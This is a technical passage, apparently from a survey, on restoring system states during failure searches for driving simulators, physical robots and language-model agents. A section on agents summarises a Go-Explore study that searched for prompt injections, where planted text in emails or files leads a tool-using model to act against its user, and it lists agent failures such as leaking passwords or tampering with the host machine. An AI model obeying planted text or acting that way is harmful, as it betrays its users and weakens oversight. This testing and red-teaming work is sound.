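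The policy adjusts five points that define the other vehicle's entire path, using three numbers for each, rather than steering the vehicle from moment to moment. The simulator then runs the full ten-second scenario, and the policy receives the result and adjusts the path again, up to 200 times. GOOSE also learns from failed attempts by treating the result as if it had been the goal, a technique called hindsight experience replay.

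The method produced crashes in three situations: when a vehicle ahead braked, when a vehicle cut in, and when a vehicle left the lane and revealed another one ahead. During training, it reached its goals more reliably than two general-purpose learning algorithms did. The tested system was a simple formula that controls only acceleration and braking, so more capable driving software might be much harder to make crash.

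GOOSE needs only an initial reset because every adjustment starts a new run. It never returns to the middle of a run and has no archive, so it does not show whether a trained policy can replace state restoration. Returning to the middle of a ten-second scenario would also save little time.

### Steering the street instead of the car

In an Atari game, the policy controls the character whose position defines the cell, whereas a tester's policy controls only the disturbances. The tester's policy can move a pedestrian to the kerb directly, but to get the car to 30 miles per hour behind a van, it has to arrange the traffic so that the driving software reaches that speed. If the software reaches it only occasionally, even a perfect policy will often fail to bring the system back to that state.

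The fixed system makes the policy easier to train, because the car's responses do not change during training and early experience stays valid. A software update may change those responses, so the tester then has to check the return success rate again and perhaps retrain the policy.

A policy rewarded only for reaching the earlier state will use any disturbance that works, including a sudden sprint by the pedestrian or an implausible burst of sensor noise. This is a problem when the tester wants the most likely failure, because the disturbances used to get back also affect the run's probability. Ten extra disturbances that each have a 1 in 100 chance make the run 10²⁰ times less likely. The tester should therefore also reward the policy for choosing likely disturbances, and judge how likely each crash is from all the disturbances in its run.

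The reward sizes from the Atari experiments would not work here. In adaptive stress testing, a disturbance with a 1 in 100 chance lowers the reward by about 4.6 points, the natural logarithm of 100. If reaching the next cell added only 1 point, the policy might get a higher total reward by staying where it was.

An important advantage of returning by policy over partial restoration is that every crash comes from an uninterrupted run of the whole system. The driving software's memory therefore matches what happened on the street, and the tester can rule out an incomplete saved state as the cause of the crash.

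### The same cell with a different memory

Arriving in the right cell does not restore the hidden state. Suppose a pedestrian stands behind a parked van. In one run the pedestrian walked there in full view, so the driving software still tracks them and slows down. In another run the van hid them as they approached, so the software has not detected them. If the cell records only positions and speeds, both runs end in the same cell, but only the second may lead to a crash.

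*Lucid Dreaming for Experience Replay* (Du, Warnell and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that improved learning on Atari games by restoring past states and letting the agent try again with its current policy. For use outside simulators, the paper suggests returning a robot to a similar state instead of an identical one, but leaves this to future work. A similar state may well be good enough for training, since a robot has to handle many variations anyway, but it may not be enough to recreate a particular failure.

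Following the archived route should help, because the software then observes similar events in a similar order. But a ten-cell window lets the policy skip up to nine cells, including, perhaps, the one where the pedestrian was visible. A tester could use a narrower window or require the policy to pass through certain cells.

The cells could also include visible signs of the software's memory, such as whether the car has begun to brake or how long the pedestrian has been out of sight. This makes cells harder to reach and increases their number, since adding three yes-or-no features, for example, can multiply it by eight.

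### Rare cells and failed returns

A policy learns from experience, but the search prioritizes returning to the cells that the policy has the least experience reaching. If a near miss occurred only once, there is only one recorded route to it. Self-imitation can train the policy on that record many times, but the record contains no example of how to recover when the traffic behaves differently.

Training may also take more steps than it saves. The policy-based run on Montezuma's Revenge took 12 billion frames, or 3 billion decisions at four frames each. At ten decisions a second, that would be about nine and a half years of simulated driving. A street scene with a few stages may need much less. In the five-stage driving example, replay that repeats each stage half the time took 1.03 million steps. A policy that always arrived by equally short routes would take 150,000, so training would reduce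 the total only if it took fewer than 880,000 steps.

The deeper the failure, the more steps a tester can use to train a policy and still save steps overall. With fifty stages, replay that works 90% of the time at each stage takes about 700 million steps. A policy that works 99% of the time would take about 18 million, which leaves about 680 million for training. The same policy can return the system to every cell in the archive, so the tester needs to train it only once per version of the software. However, policies are least reliable on long routes.

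A failed return does not show that a state is unreachable. The policy may need more training, the software's stored data may differ from the original run, or the original run may have depended on luck. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that this policy's success rate is below about 1%, but another policy might still succeed often. The tester should keep the original record because it is still evidence that the state occurred.

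Ecoffet and colleagues suggest tracking the success rate for each cell and keeping an old route until the policy can follow the new one reliably. They did not need this for their two games and leave it to future research. In a safety test, a tester following this rule could discard the unlucky route that leads to an accident, so the tester should keep both routes.

Uneven return rates also affect which scenes the search covers. If the policy returns easily to motorway scenes but rarely to junctions, most exploration will take place on motorways. The search may then find few failures at junctions even if the software performs badly there. A test report should therefore give the return success rate for each type of scene alongside the failures.

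### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to compare state restoration, replay and a trained return policy when searching for failures in the same system. The two versions of Go-Explore differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the return method. Guo and colleagues compared a policy with replay, but their agents were learning to score points or complete tasks. Koren and Kochenderfer searched for failures using Go-Explore without a return policy. Ransiek and colleagues used a policy, but their method did not return to earlier states.

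Such an experiment would need a simulator that can restore the whole set-up faithfully, including the driving software. One group of searches would restore earlier states directly, and the others would return by replay, return by policy or start every run afresh. All the groups should have the same disturbances and the same budget of simulated steps, including the steps spent on training and failed returns. The groups that return to earlier states should also use the same cells and the same rule for choosing among them. At first, every group should explore with random actions, because a policy that also explores could find more failures for reasons unrelated to how it returns.

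The main result would be how many distinct failures each group finds and how likely those failures are. The researchers should also vary the amount of randomness and the depth of the failures. Without randomness, replay should beat the policy because replay needs no training. As randomness increases, the policy should eventually overtake replay, and the experiment would show how much randomness that takes.

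A further test could measure the effect of hidden memory. The researchers would restore one near miss several hundred times, continue each run with new random numbers, and count the crashes. They would then use the trained policy to return the system to the same cell the same number of times, and again continue each run and count the crashes. If 40% of the restored runs crash but only 10% of the policy's runs do, the policy is reaching the right cell without recreating the danger.

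## What can be tested when a real machine cannot even be reset to its start?

Replay and return policies both assume that the tester can reset the system to its start. Resetting a real machine can take a person several minutes, and some failures make it impossible. Testers can still search for failures on the machine, but mostly for those that someone can fix afterwards.

### Why a real machine rarely starts afresh

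After each trial of a physical robot, someone usually has to put the objects back. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of robot controllers that took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human work. Even a careful reset is only approximate. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on training a humanoid robot for particular tasks, notes that small differences in object placement, lighting or wear can make a task considerably harder or easier.

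The machine also changes during the test as batteries drain, gripper pads wear smooth and motors heat up. In AutoEval, a system that tests robot arms around the clock, one drawer-opening policy scored steadily for about eight hours before its scores fell. Zhou and colleagues blame overheated motors and now pause the tests for 20 minutes every six hours. The pauses make comparisons between policies fairer, but a safety tester also needs runs with hot motors if the robot will work long shifts.

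Some failures damage the machine. If a robot arm's wrist breaks, the tester can repair it, but the arm may not behave exactly as it did before the failure.

### Reversible, costly to reverse and irreversible

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state reversible if it is in the same connected group as the starting states. Two states are connected if some policy has a non-zero chance of getting from each to the other. For a tester, this definition is too generous in one way and too strict in another. A one-in-a-million chance of getting back makes a state reversible, while a cup that has rolled off the table is in an irreversible state, even though a person could pick it up in seconds. Three categories are more useful in a test:

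- A state is **reversible** if the machine can return to an acceptable starting condition by itself, with a stated probability and within a stated time.
- It is **costly to reverse** if the return needs a person, a spare part or a long wait.
- It is **irreversible** if nothing the tester can do will bring back the same machine and objects in the same condition.

How reversible an event is depends on what the machine can do. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, trained a humanoid robot to fall softly and get up again. Many falls are reversible for that robot but hard to reverse for one that has to wait for help. Reversibility is also different from severity. A robot that swings a knife past someone's face can easily return to its start.

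If nobody steps in, every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too. Xie and colleagues use this to reduce the number of states a person must label. The person checks the middle of a recorded run, decides whether the robot could still have recovered, and repeats this on the half that contains the change. For a run of 10,000 steps, about 14 checks are enough. A tester could use the same method to find when recovery became impossible in a failed run.

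### Learning to undo

Reset-free reinforcement learning trains a robot with few or no human resets. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, did this by training two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy, a goal-conditioned policy with one fixed goal, undoes the attempt:

1. In state s, the forward policy proposes an action a.
2. The algorithm estimates Q_reset(s, a), the future reward that the reset policy would earn after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this is roughly the probability of getting back.
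3. If the estimate is below a threshold Q_min, the algorithm cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.
4. Otherwise the robot takes the action and the attempt continues. When the attempt ends, the reset policy takes over.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the algorithm asks for a "hard reset", which on a real robot means a person.

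A single network's value for an unfamiliar state can be badly wrong, so the standard set-up used 20 networks and aborted if any of them gave a value below the threshold.

All the experiments were in simulation. When an arm had to push a puck to a target, the method used half as many hard resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward. For a robot running along a cliff, it used about a tenth as many. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening training.

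The method has two limitations that matter for real machines. It cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. It also treats all hard resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts as no worse than pushing a block out of reach.

The EARL benchmark showed how far such methods were from replacing resets. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested them on six simulated tasks, with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary algorithm with resets roughly a thousand times as often. On three of the tasks, the best possible score was 1:

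| | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and reset policies, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary learning, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reset policy was enough for the mug and the door, but it did not help with the peg, which got stuck around the goal box.

Large pre-trained models have the same difficulty. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two such models further on simulated tasks in which an arm moves objects around a table. One succeeded in 65% of trials after training with a reset before every task, 25% with a reset every four tasks, and 2% with a reset every 32. Returning the arm to its usual pose between tasks helped, but objects still drifted out of reach.

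Adding a learned reset policy did not improve on the rare scheduled resets alone. Resetting the scene whenever an object had left the table or the arm's reach raised success from 14% to 64%. Detecting when this had happened relied on the simulator's exact record of where everything was, so a real robot would need cameras to detect it.

### Results on real robots

AutoEval's developers train a reset policy for each task on about 100 demonstrations. On drawer tasks, AutoEval ran about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed human help only three times. These tasks have a single step, so a trial can end in only a few ways.

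Longer tasks can go wrong at any step, and each failure leaves a different scene. *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HALTER, a system for resetting such scenes. It tracks the objects with cameras, then uses a language model to plan a reset from a library of short skills, such as closing a drawer or putting a lemon back on its plate. On four multi-step tasks, HALTER restored the scene in 76% of trials, compared with 52% for a reset policy like AutoEval's. On three new tasks with the same objects, the figures were 75% and 1%.

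In 91% of cases, HALTER correctly detected whether a reset had worked. When it accepts a failed reset, a search would link any failure in the next trial to the wrong starting conditions, as it would after an undetected replay error.

A machine can also start each attempt from whatever scene the last one left. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, gave a robot arm four pairs of tasks that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, a vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible, and the system favours those with low recent success. The average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%.

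| | Attempts | Times a person had to help |
|---|---|---|
| AutoEval, single-step tasks | About 850 | 3 |
| Reset policy of AutoEval's kind, multi-step tasks | 100 | 46 |
| HALTER, the same multi-step tasks | 100 | 25 |
| Fang and colleagues, paired tasks | 456 | 30 |

The number of interventions does not show how long each one took. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, logged time, joint movement and human help for a small arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. In sessions where the arm asked for help after two failures in a row, people spent 10.4 seconds helping per success. Dealing with cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach accounted for 7.1 of those seconds, a figure that includes one 130-second repair. Avoidable calls for help accounted for only 0.8 seconds.

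*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to restoring a state partway through a task. Coding agents wrote reset procedures that can put a real robot at the start of the hardest phase, such as just before it inserts a pin. The resulting policies reached a 99% success rate on several precise tasks, with up to eight tries per trial. A search for failures could use such a procedure to return to a promising arrangement many times. The procedure restores the positions of the robot and the objects, but not motor temperatures or gripper wear.

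### Safe return against failure search

A reset policy is useful only in states from which the machine can return to its start, and many serious failures happen in states from which it cannot. If every collision would happen past the point where the algorithm aborts, the test will record no collisions however long it runs. Even ten thousand such runs would show only that the abort rule works, not that the controller is safe.

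Early aborts also change the system under test. In training, the algorithm interrupts a policy that is still learning, but in a safety test it would override the finished controller just when the tester needs to see its reaction. If the algorithm aborted as a glass began to slip, the tester would not learn whether the controller would have caught the glass or dropped it.

Sensible rules for keeping a test running can still remove evidence. AutoEval confines the arm to a safe workspace. If a motor fails after a hard contact, the system restarts the motor, repeats the trial and excludes the failed one from the results. Zhou and colleagues found that this happened in many of the 50 trials they examined on a task with a toy sink. Excluding these trials may be reasonable when comparing how well policies do a task, but a safety tester should count them, because an arm that hits a sink hard enough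 to stop a motor might also hit a hand. ENPIRE counts leaving the safe limits as a failed trial, which at least keeps the event in the record.

A good failure search also makes resets harder, because it targets unusual states, where a reset policy, like any return policy, is least reliable. Fang and colleagues report that people had to step in mainly when a failure left objects in positions that the training data barely covered.

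The tester can still learn from each abort by recording the state, the proposed action and the estimated chance of return. Many aborts in similar situations may indicate a real danger or only a poorly trained reset policy, so the tester has to investigate them before calling them failures.

### Near misses and gentler failures

Testers can study part of an irreversible failure without causing all of it, for example by searching for near misses. If a robot arm carries a glass, the tester can measure how far the glass slips in the gripper, look for conditions that increase the slip, and stop each trial when the slip reaches one centimetre.

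Testers can also stage the failure with less energy. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so an arm that hits something at 0.25 metres per second has a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 1 metre per second. The energy of a fall is proportional to its height, so a glass that falls 2 centimetres lands with a fortieth of the energy of one that falls 80. Padding reduces the peak force further.

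Researchers already do this with humanoid robots. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm supports a small humanoid while it learns to walk. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls hard on the arm, the system stops and the arm lifts it back up. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a researcher pushed over a real robot that was walking in place, and it braced itself against the ground.

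These tests leave important questions open:

- **Detection:** In the pushing test, the researchers switched to the falling policy at the moment of the push. The test therefore did not show whether the robot would have noticed the fall in time.
- **Damage:** A glass that survives a 2-centimetre drop may still shatter at 80, because materials can break suddenly above a certain force. The surroundings matter as well. *SafeFall* (2025), which describes a system that predicts falls and limits the damage, notes that certain terrain features often cause the worst damage.
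- **Speed:** If a controller reacts 0.1 seconds late, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time. At a quarter of the speed it travels only 2.5, so the slower test may hide the problem.
- **Substitutes:** A foam cup is lighter than a full glass and looks different, so the controller may grip it differently.
- **What happens next:** A near miss does not show how often the same situation would end in a failure, or how the controller would behave with a bent finger or a broken sensor.

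A tester can explore the more dangerous versions of a test in simulation first. *Recova* (2026) describes a system that studies failures and recoveries in a digital copy of the scene and then checks and refines its policies on real robots.

### An arm that drops mugs

Suppose a tester searches for ways a robot arm might drop a mug while moving it from a table to a shelf. The search varies the mug's position, the direction of its handle, the weight of its contents and the strength of a nudge to the arm. It could also vary the mug's shape. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search for small changes to ordinary objects that make a robot fail to grasp or insert them.

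| What happens | Category | Can the tester repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| The mug slips and lands upright on the table | Reversible | Yes, the arm can pick it up again |
| The mug lands on its side, where the arm cannot grip it | Costly to reverse | Yes, after a person turns it over |
| A plastic mug falls on the floor | Costly to reverse | Yes, after a person fetches it |
| A china mug breaks | Irreversible for that mug | Only with another mug, which may differ slightly |
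| The arm hits the shelf and breaks its wrist | Irreversible for that arm | No, the experiment ends unless there is a spare arm |

Most interruptions will probably be minor. Of the 30 rescues in Fang and colleagues' six-hour run, 21 followed a drop into an awkward position and only two involved an object out of reach. If each rescue took a minute, the 30 would take half an hour. If a search for failures made rescues five times as common, someone would spend two and a half hours on them over the same 456 attempts.

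When the search finds a promising near miss, such as the arm holding the mug by its rim, the tester can write a procedure that recreates it. The arm can then repeat that grip 50 times with a plastic mug over a padded table, while the tester tries a different nudge each time. This is a physical version of returning to an archived cell, and it works as long as the arm can recreate the grip closely enough.

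Failures that wreck the arm limit the search much more. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the wrist, the arm has a 63% chance of surviving 456 attempts. If the search gets better at finding dangerous conditions and the risk per attempt rises to 1 in 100, the chance of survival falls to 1%, so a more effective search tends to end sooner.

The tester should therefore begin with plastic mugs and low speeds, use china mugs for the conditions that caused the most slipping, and leave full-speed collisions until last. A collision that breaks the wrist gives only one result. Restoring a snapshot of the control unit's memory would not mend the wrist, so the tester could not go back and check whether a slightly weaker nudge would have been harmless.

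## Can the environment of a language-model agent be restored?

A language-model agent is easier to return to an earlier state than a robot arm, as long as the agent has only changed things on a computer the tester controls. Such an agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next action. Testers look for failures such as deleting the wrong files or leaking a password. Whether they can go back to the moment before a failure depends on where the agent's earlier actions took effect.

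### Four parts of an agent's state

Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in a company's ordering software and email a summary to a customer. It edits two files, installs a library, starts a test server and emails the customer a question. It then opens a file of passwords it does not need, and closes it. A tester who sees this near miss wants to return to the moment when the file was open and find out whether the agent ever puts a password in the summary.

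| Part of the state | In the example | Can the tester restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The task, the agent's messages and the results of its commands | Yes, by copying the text |
| Files | The two edits and the new library | Yes, if the saved copy covers every place where the agent can write |
| Running processes | The test server and the data it holds in memory | Yes, with a tool that saves memory |
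| Outside services | The customer's inbox | Usually not |

The transcript is the easiest part to restore because the model keeps no memory between calls. The program sends the whole text each time, so sending the same text to the same model restores the earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which a developer can restore only if the agent's actions allow it. A saved copy of the transcript has to include everything the program sends, such as hidden instructions, summaries of earlier text and notes from previous sessions. An outside tester may not have access to all of this.

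The rewind functions in current products restore only some of these parts. In Claude Code, a coding agent, rewinding undoes the agent's direct file edits but not changes it made by running shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. The library in the example would probably stay installed. According to Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit, a rewind restores the current session's data but not data stored for the user or the whole application, and developers are responsible for restoring outside systems.

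A partial rewind can itself cause failures. If the tester restores the transcript but not the files, the agent finds a library that it has no record of installing. It might delete the library as suspicious, and the tester would then record a harmful deletion caused by the incomplete restore.

### Why the same transcript continues differently

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program running it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Two runs from the same transcript can therefore diverge after a few words and end in different actions.

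An agent restored to the same state can continue differently each time, which helps a search explore. A restored driving simulator gives a new result only if the tester supplies new disturbances. If the agent leaks a password in 2% of continuations from a restored state with the file open, 150 tries give the tester a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

The same randomness makes replay unreliable. Suppose the near miss came after 30 actions, and the agent has a 90% chance of repeating each one in a rerun from the start. It would then reach the near miss by the same route in only about 4% of attempts.

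The tester can set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero, so that the program always takes the most likely token. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the output can still vary, because rounding differences in graphics processors can change the tokens. An agent at temperature zero may also behave differently from the one people use.

A better solution is for the tester to repeat the 30 actions recorded in the transcript in a fresh environment, copy the transcript, and let the model choose actions only from the 31st onwards. This works as long as the repeated actions have the same results. If a website has changed in the meantime, the transcript describes a page that no longer exists, so the tester should compare each new result with the recorded one.

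### Actions that reach outside services

Many outside services protect against accidental repeat requests. A bank, for instance, may ignore a second payment request with the same reference number. This protection relies on a program sending an identical request when it tries again. A restored agent writes its request again and may use a new reference number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment.

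Zheng and colleagues tested this with simulated services, including a bank. They restored an agent to a point just before an action it had already completed. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials, but in none of the ten trials without a restore. The experiment used one model and deliberately created the conditions for a repeat, so it shows how the problem can occur but not how often it does in practice. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports finding no general mechanism that ties an agent's effects on outside services to its checkpoints.

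A search makes the problem worse because it returns to the same moment many times. If it tries 500 continuations from the point where the password file is open, the customer could receive 500 summaries. The customer might also reply, and later tries would then no longer start from the same state because the reply would reach the agent.

### Saving files and memory together

Developers have made more progress with the files and processes inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent runs its commands. Some coding agents save versions of the code. SWE-Search, for example, keeps them in a tree of commits, as *TreeFlex* (2026) describes. Going back to an earlier commit undoes edits to the code, but it doesn't stop a test server or clear its memory.

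A snapshot of the whole virtual machine includes the server, but it also covers a great deal that has not changed. In the coding searches that Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, analysed, one step changed on average about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox, their sandbox, therefore saves only the changes:

- It stores files in layers. At a checkpoint it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it, which receives all later changes. To go back, it switches to the layers that belonged to the checkpoint.
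- It makes a frozen copy of the agent's process, which shares all unchanged memory with the original. To go back, it stops the current process and starts a new one from the frozen copy.

The new process can act only after the files have switched, so memory and files always come from the same moment. Without this rule, a process could keep using the contents of a file that no longer exists.

Dong and colleagues measured average times on programming tasks, and compared DeltaBox with two sandboxes that save virtual machines and with a method that copies the files and repeats the agent's actions:

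| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying files and repeating actions | 313 ms, once per search | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox saves state while the agent waits for the model's next response, so saving does not delay the agent. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen copy to free memory, it restores the process from a saved image instead, which takes 9.29 ms.

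A search restored about 28 states on average. At these speeds, the restores take a total of 0.05 seconds with DeltaBox, 12 seconds with E2B and more than six and a half minutes by replaying the actions. Only about half of the replay time is spent on the actions, because the method also has to restart the agent and reload its data.

DeltaBox restores a state about 230 times as fast as E2B, but the whole search speeds up much less because the model's responses and the agent's commands take most of the time. The search took 1–2% longer with DeltaBox and 64–86% longer with E2B than it would if saving and restoring were instant. A tester who already uses virtual-machine snapshots could therefore cut the running time by roughly 40% by switching to DeltaBox. The saving would be smaller with a model slower than the 30-billion-parameter one used in these tests.

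DeltaBox runs many branches of a search inside one virtual machine. The branches share the operating system's kernel and all files outside the task repository that DeltaBox manages, and DeltaBox restores neither. If the agent changes a system-wide setting in one branch, the change can affect the others. A tester looking for agents that tamper with the machine they run on would need a separate virtual machine for each branch. DeltaBox also saves states only between actions, so a search cannot return to the middle of a command. It does not undo changes on remote services.

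### Saving only the disk

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, do not save memory, because saving it at every step of a long task would take too much storage. Their system requires every command to finish before the agent's turn ends and forbids background processes, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is either on the disk or in the transcript. After every turn, SPROUT saves the changes to the whole disk of a small virtual machine, together with the matching transcript. To return to an earlier turn, it starts a fresh machine from the saved disk.

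Like Go-Explore, which its developers cite, SPROUT keeps an archive of states to return to. But its purpose is to find successful solutions to programming tasks and use them for training. To choose a state, the model reads a failed attempt and the software test results and decides which turn to go back to, rather than favoring rarely visited states. It then writes the first turn of the new attempt.

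On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% in one attempt and 68.1% in four independent attempts. With SPROUT, it solved 85.8% and used less than half as many tokens as the four attempts.

Most of this improvement came from the guidance, not from restoring states. When SPROUT returned to the chosen turn but let the agent continue without a suggested first step, the share fell to 49.6%. When the model was told that an attempt had failed but not which tests had failed, the share was 53.1%. These versions also made fewer new attempts (183 and 153, compared with 325 for the full version), which may explain part of the difference. Still, the results agree with the theoretical work on restoring states, in which a learner that could return to any visited state sometimes needed further guidance to benefit from doing so.

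Learning from each failure before going back again also helped. In a separate experiment, eight rounds with one new attempt each solved 91.2% of the tasks, while a single round of eight attempts solved 76.1% and used about 40% more tokens. However, the eight rounds have to run one after another.

A safety tester should use this guidance to shape what the agent encounters, such as the contents of a document or the customer's reply, rather than to write the agent's own turns. If the tester's model writes the agent's next turn and the agent then leaks a password, it isn't clear that the agent would have done so on its own.

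The ban on background processes also prevents testers from observing some failures, such as an agent leaving a server open to the internet or starting a job that continues after the user has told the agent to stop. Agents that normally start a test server would have to work in another way, so the tester would be studying slightly different behaviour.

| | DeltaBox | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Restored with the agent's process, or separately if the agent runs outside the sandbox | Saved after every turn |
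| Files | The task repository that it manages | The whole disk |
| Running processes | Restored | Forbidden |
| Outside services | Not restored | Not restored |
| Failures that it excludes from a reliable test | Changes to the kernel or to files elsewhere on the machine | Anything that needs a process to keep running after a turn |

### Go-Explore as a security test

Dong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues wanted to make agents more capable. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) used Go-Explore to look for a type of security failure called prompt injection. In a prompt injection, text that an attacker has planted in an email, file or web page makes an agent act against its user's wishes. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, equipped with 12 tools for handling files, email, web pages and commands.

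An automatic detector flagged suspicious episodes. The researchers counted a flagged episode as a verified attack only if planted text led directly to a dangerous operation that succeeded. Between 70% and 90% of the flagged episodes were false alarms.

The researchers made 28 runs. Ten of these compared two ways of forming cells, with five random seeds each, and produced between 0 and 16 findings per run:

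| Random seed | Cells based on the names of the tools used | Cells that also include tool inputs, outputs and recent messages |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The more detailed cells have a higher average only because of seed 42. Without that seed, both averages are 1.75. The other 18 runs all used seed 42, so comparisons involving them are weak evidence. In one comparison, adding a reward for signs of a real attack reduced the findings from 16 to 1, but the 16 was the unusual result from the table.

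Refusals caused a more basic problem. A model that refuses a request often uses no tools, so a search that forms cells from tool use puts refusals of quite different requests in the same cell. Bhatt and colleagues report that 96% of the attempted attacks fell into a single cell. The archive then had almost nothing to build on, because it did not separate attempts that had nearly worked from those that had failed at once.

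Adding the messages to the cells separates these attempts, but two differently worded requests may be equally far from success. One run with the simple cells produced six verified attacks, while a run with the detailed cells produced none. However, the first run had a filter against suspicious prompts, lasted 150 seconds instead of 90, and made 411 tool calls instead of 84. A tester might do better with cells that record how far the agent got before it refused, such as whether it had read the planted text and whether it had begun to prepare the dangerous operation.

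The study does not show whether returning to earlier states helped. Every run used Go-Explore, none lasted longer than three minutes, and the figures for other methods are typical values from the literature. The attack counts also provide little evidence about current models. Refusals will probably remain a difficulty, though, because a model that refuses more often gives the search even fewer signs of progress. Testers should run several seeds before comparing two settings, and check the findings before counting them.

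### Web agents that retrace their steps

Web agents act through a browser, so part of their state is always on a server. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that lets such an agent try several actions and return to the most promising page. A language model scores each page by how likely it is to lead to the goal. The search takes the highest-scoring page, tries up to five actions from it and adds the resulting pages to its list of pages to explore.

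The search returns to an earlier page by resetting the website and repeating the actions that led to that page. The browser's back button is not enough, because it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed into a form. Replay worked well here because the researchers ran their own copies of the websites, which they could reset and which they treated as deterministic, and because each route had at most five actions.

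On 200 tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 24.5% without a search to 32% when it could examine five pages before each decision, and to 37% with 20 pages. When Koh and colleagues instead let the agent make several complete attempts and chose the best one, the success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Five complete attempts took about as much computation as the five-page search, so going back to earlier states worked slightly better for the same computation.

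A tester cannot reset a live website. The agent in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) records the address of every page it visits and reopens an earlier one when it decides to go back. On one set of tasks on live websites, this method raised the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 38% to 44%. *See and Remember* (2026) describes a similar agent that keeps the addresses in a stack and returns to the last good page when it reaches a dead end.

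Reopening a web address restores the page but not necessarily the data behind it. For example, a product that an agent has put in a shopping basket is usually still in the basket when the agent returns to the shop's front page. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot undo irreversible changes.

An agent can also try to undo its own actions, as a return policy does. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for desktop software that uses its recorded history to work out how to return to an earlier state. It tried to return in 35.8% of tasks, and 65.5% of its returns succeeded, averaging 2.72 steps. In the Chrome browser, more than 80% succeeded. A language model judges from screenshots whether a return has worked, so it could miss a changed setting that isn't on the screen.

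### Checking a return before relying on it

WebOperator, which Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) developed, tests a return in a second browser tab before the agent relies on it:

1. It finds the nearest page on the route that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh.
2. It opens this page in the second tab.
3. It repeats the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a form. Before each one, it checks that the relevant button or field and its surroundings match the record.
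4. If something does not match, it gives up the return and leaves the original tab as it was. Otherwise the agent continues from the restored page.

Most of the improvement came from choosing better actions, not from checking returns. On 155 tasks with GPT-4o, an agent that considered several actions but never went back solved 85. Adding a simple tree search reduced this to 80. With a better rule for choosing the next action, the agent solved 91, and checking returns in a second tab added two more. Dihan and colleagues warn that if a website changes constantly, every return may fail, and the search can then only move forwards.

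The check also depends on what counts as a match. *SynWeaver* (2026) describes a comparison that first checks the address, then the text and structure of the page, and if necessary an image of it. It ignores all digits in the text. Ignoring digits makes sense for pages with clocks and visitor counters, but a safety tester would miss the difference between an account with $500 and one with $1,000. The tester should list the details that matter for the failure, such as balances, recipients and permissions, and require those to match exactly.

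### Destructive actions

On the web, opening a dialog box or setting a search filter is usually reversible. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) treats submitting a form as irreversible by default, because it typically has lasting effects on the server.

Web agents that use search try to avoid or postpone irreversible actions. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise these actions so that the search never tries them. WebOperator postpones them. Before a click, it checks the element's type and label, and treats most buttons as risky. After the click, it checks the browser's network requests, counting those that send, change or delete data as destructive and those that only fetch data as safe. The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged.

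Once WebOperator has confirmed a destructive action, it discards all earlier states and starts a new search tree from the current page. This is sensible because the earlier pages may now show different data or no longer exist.

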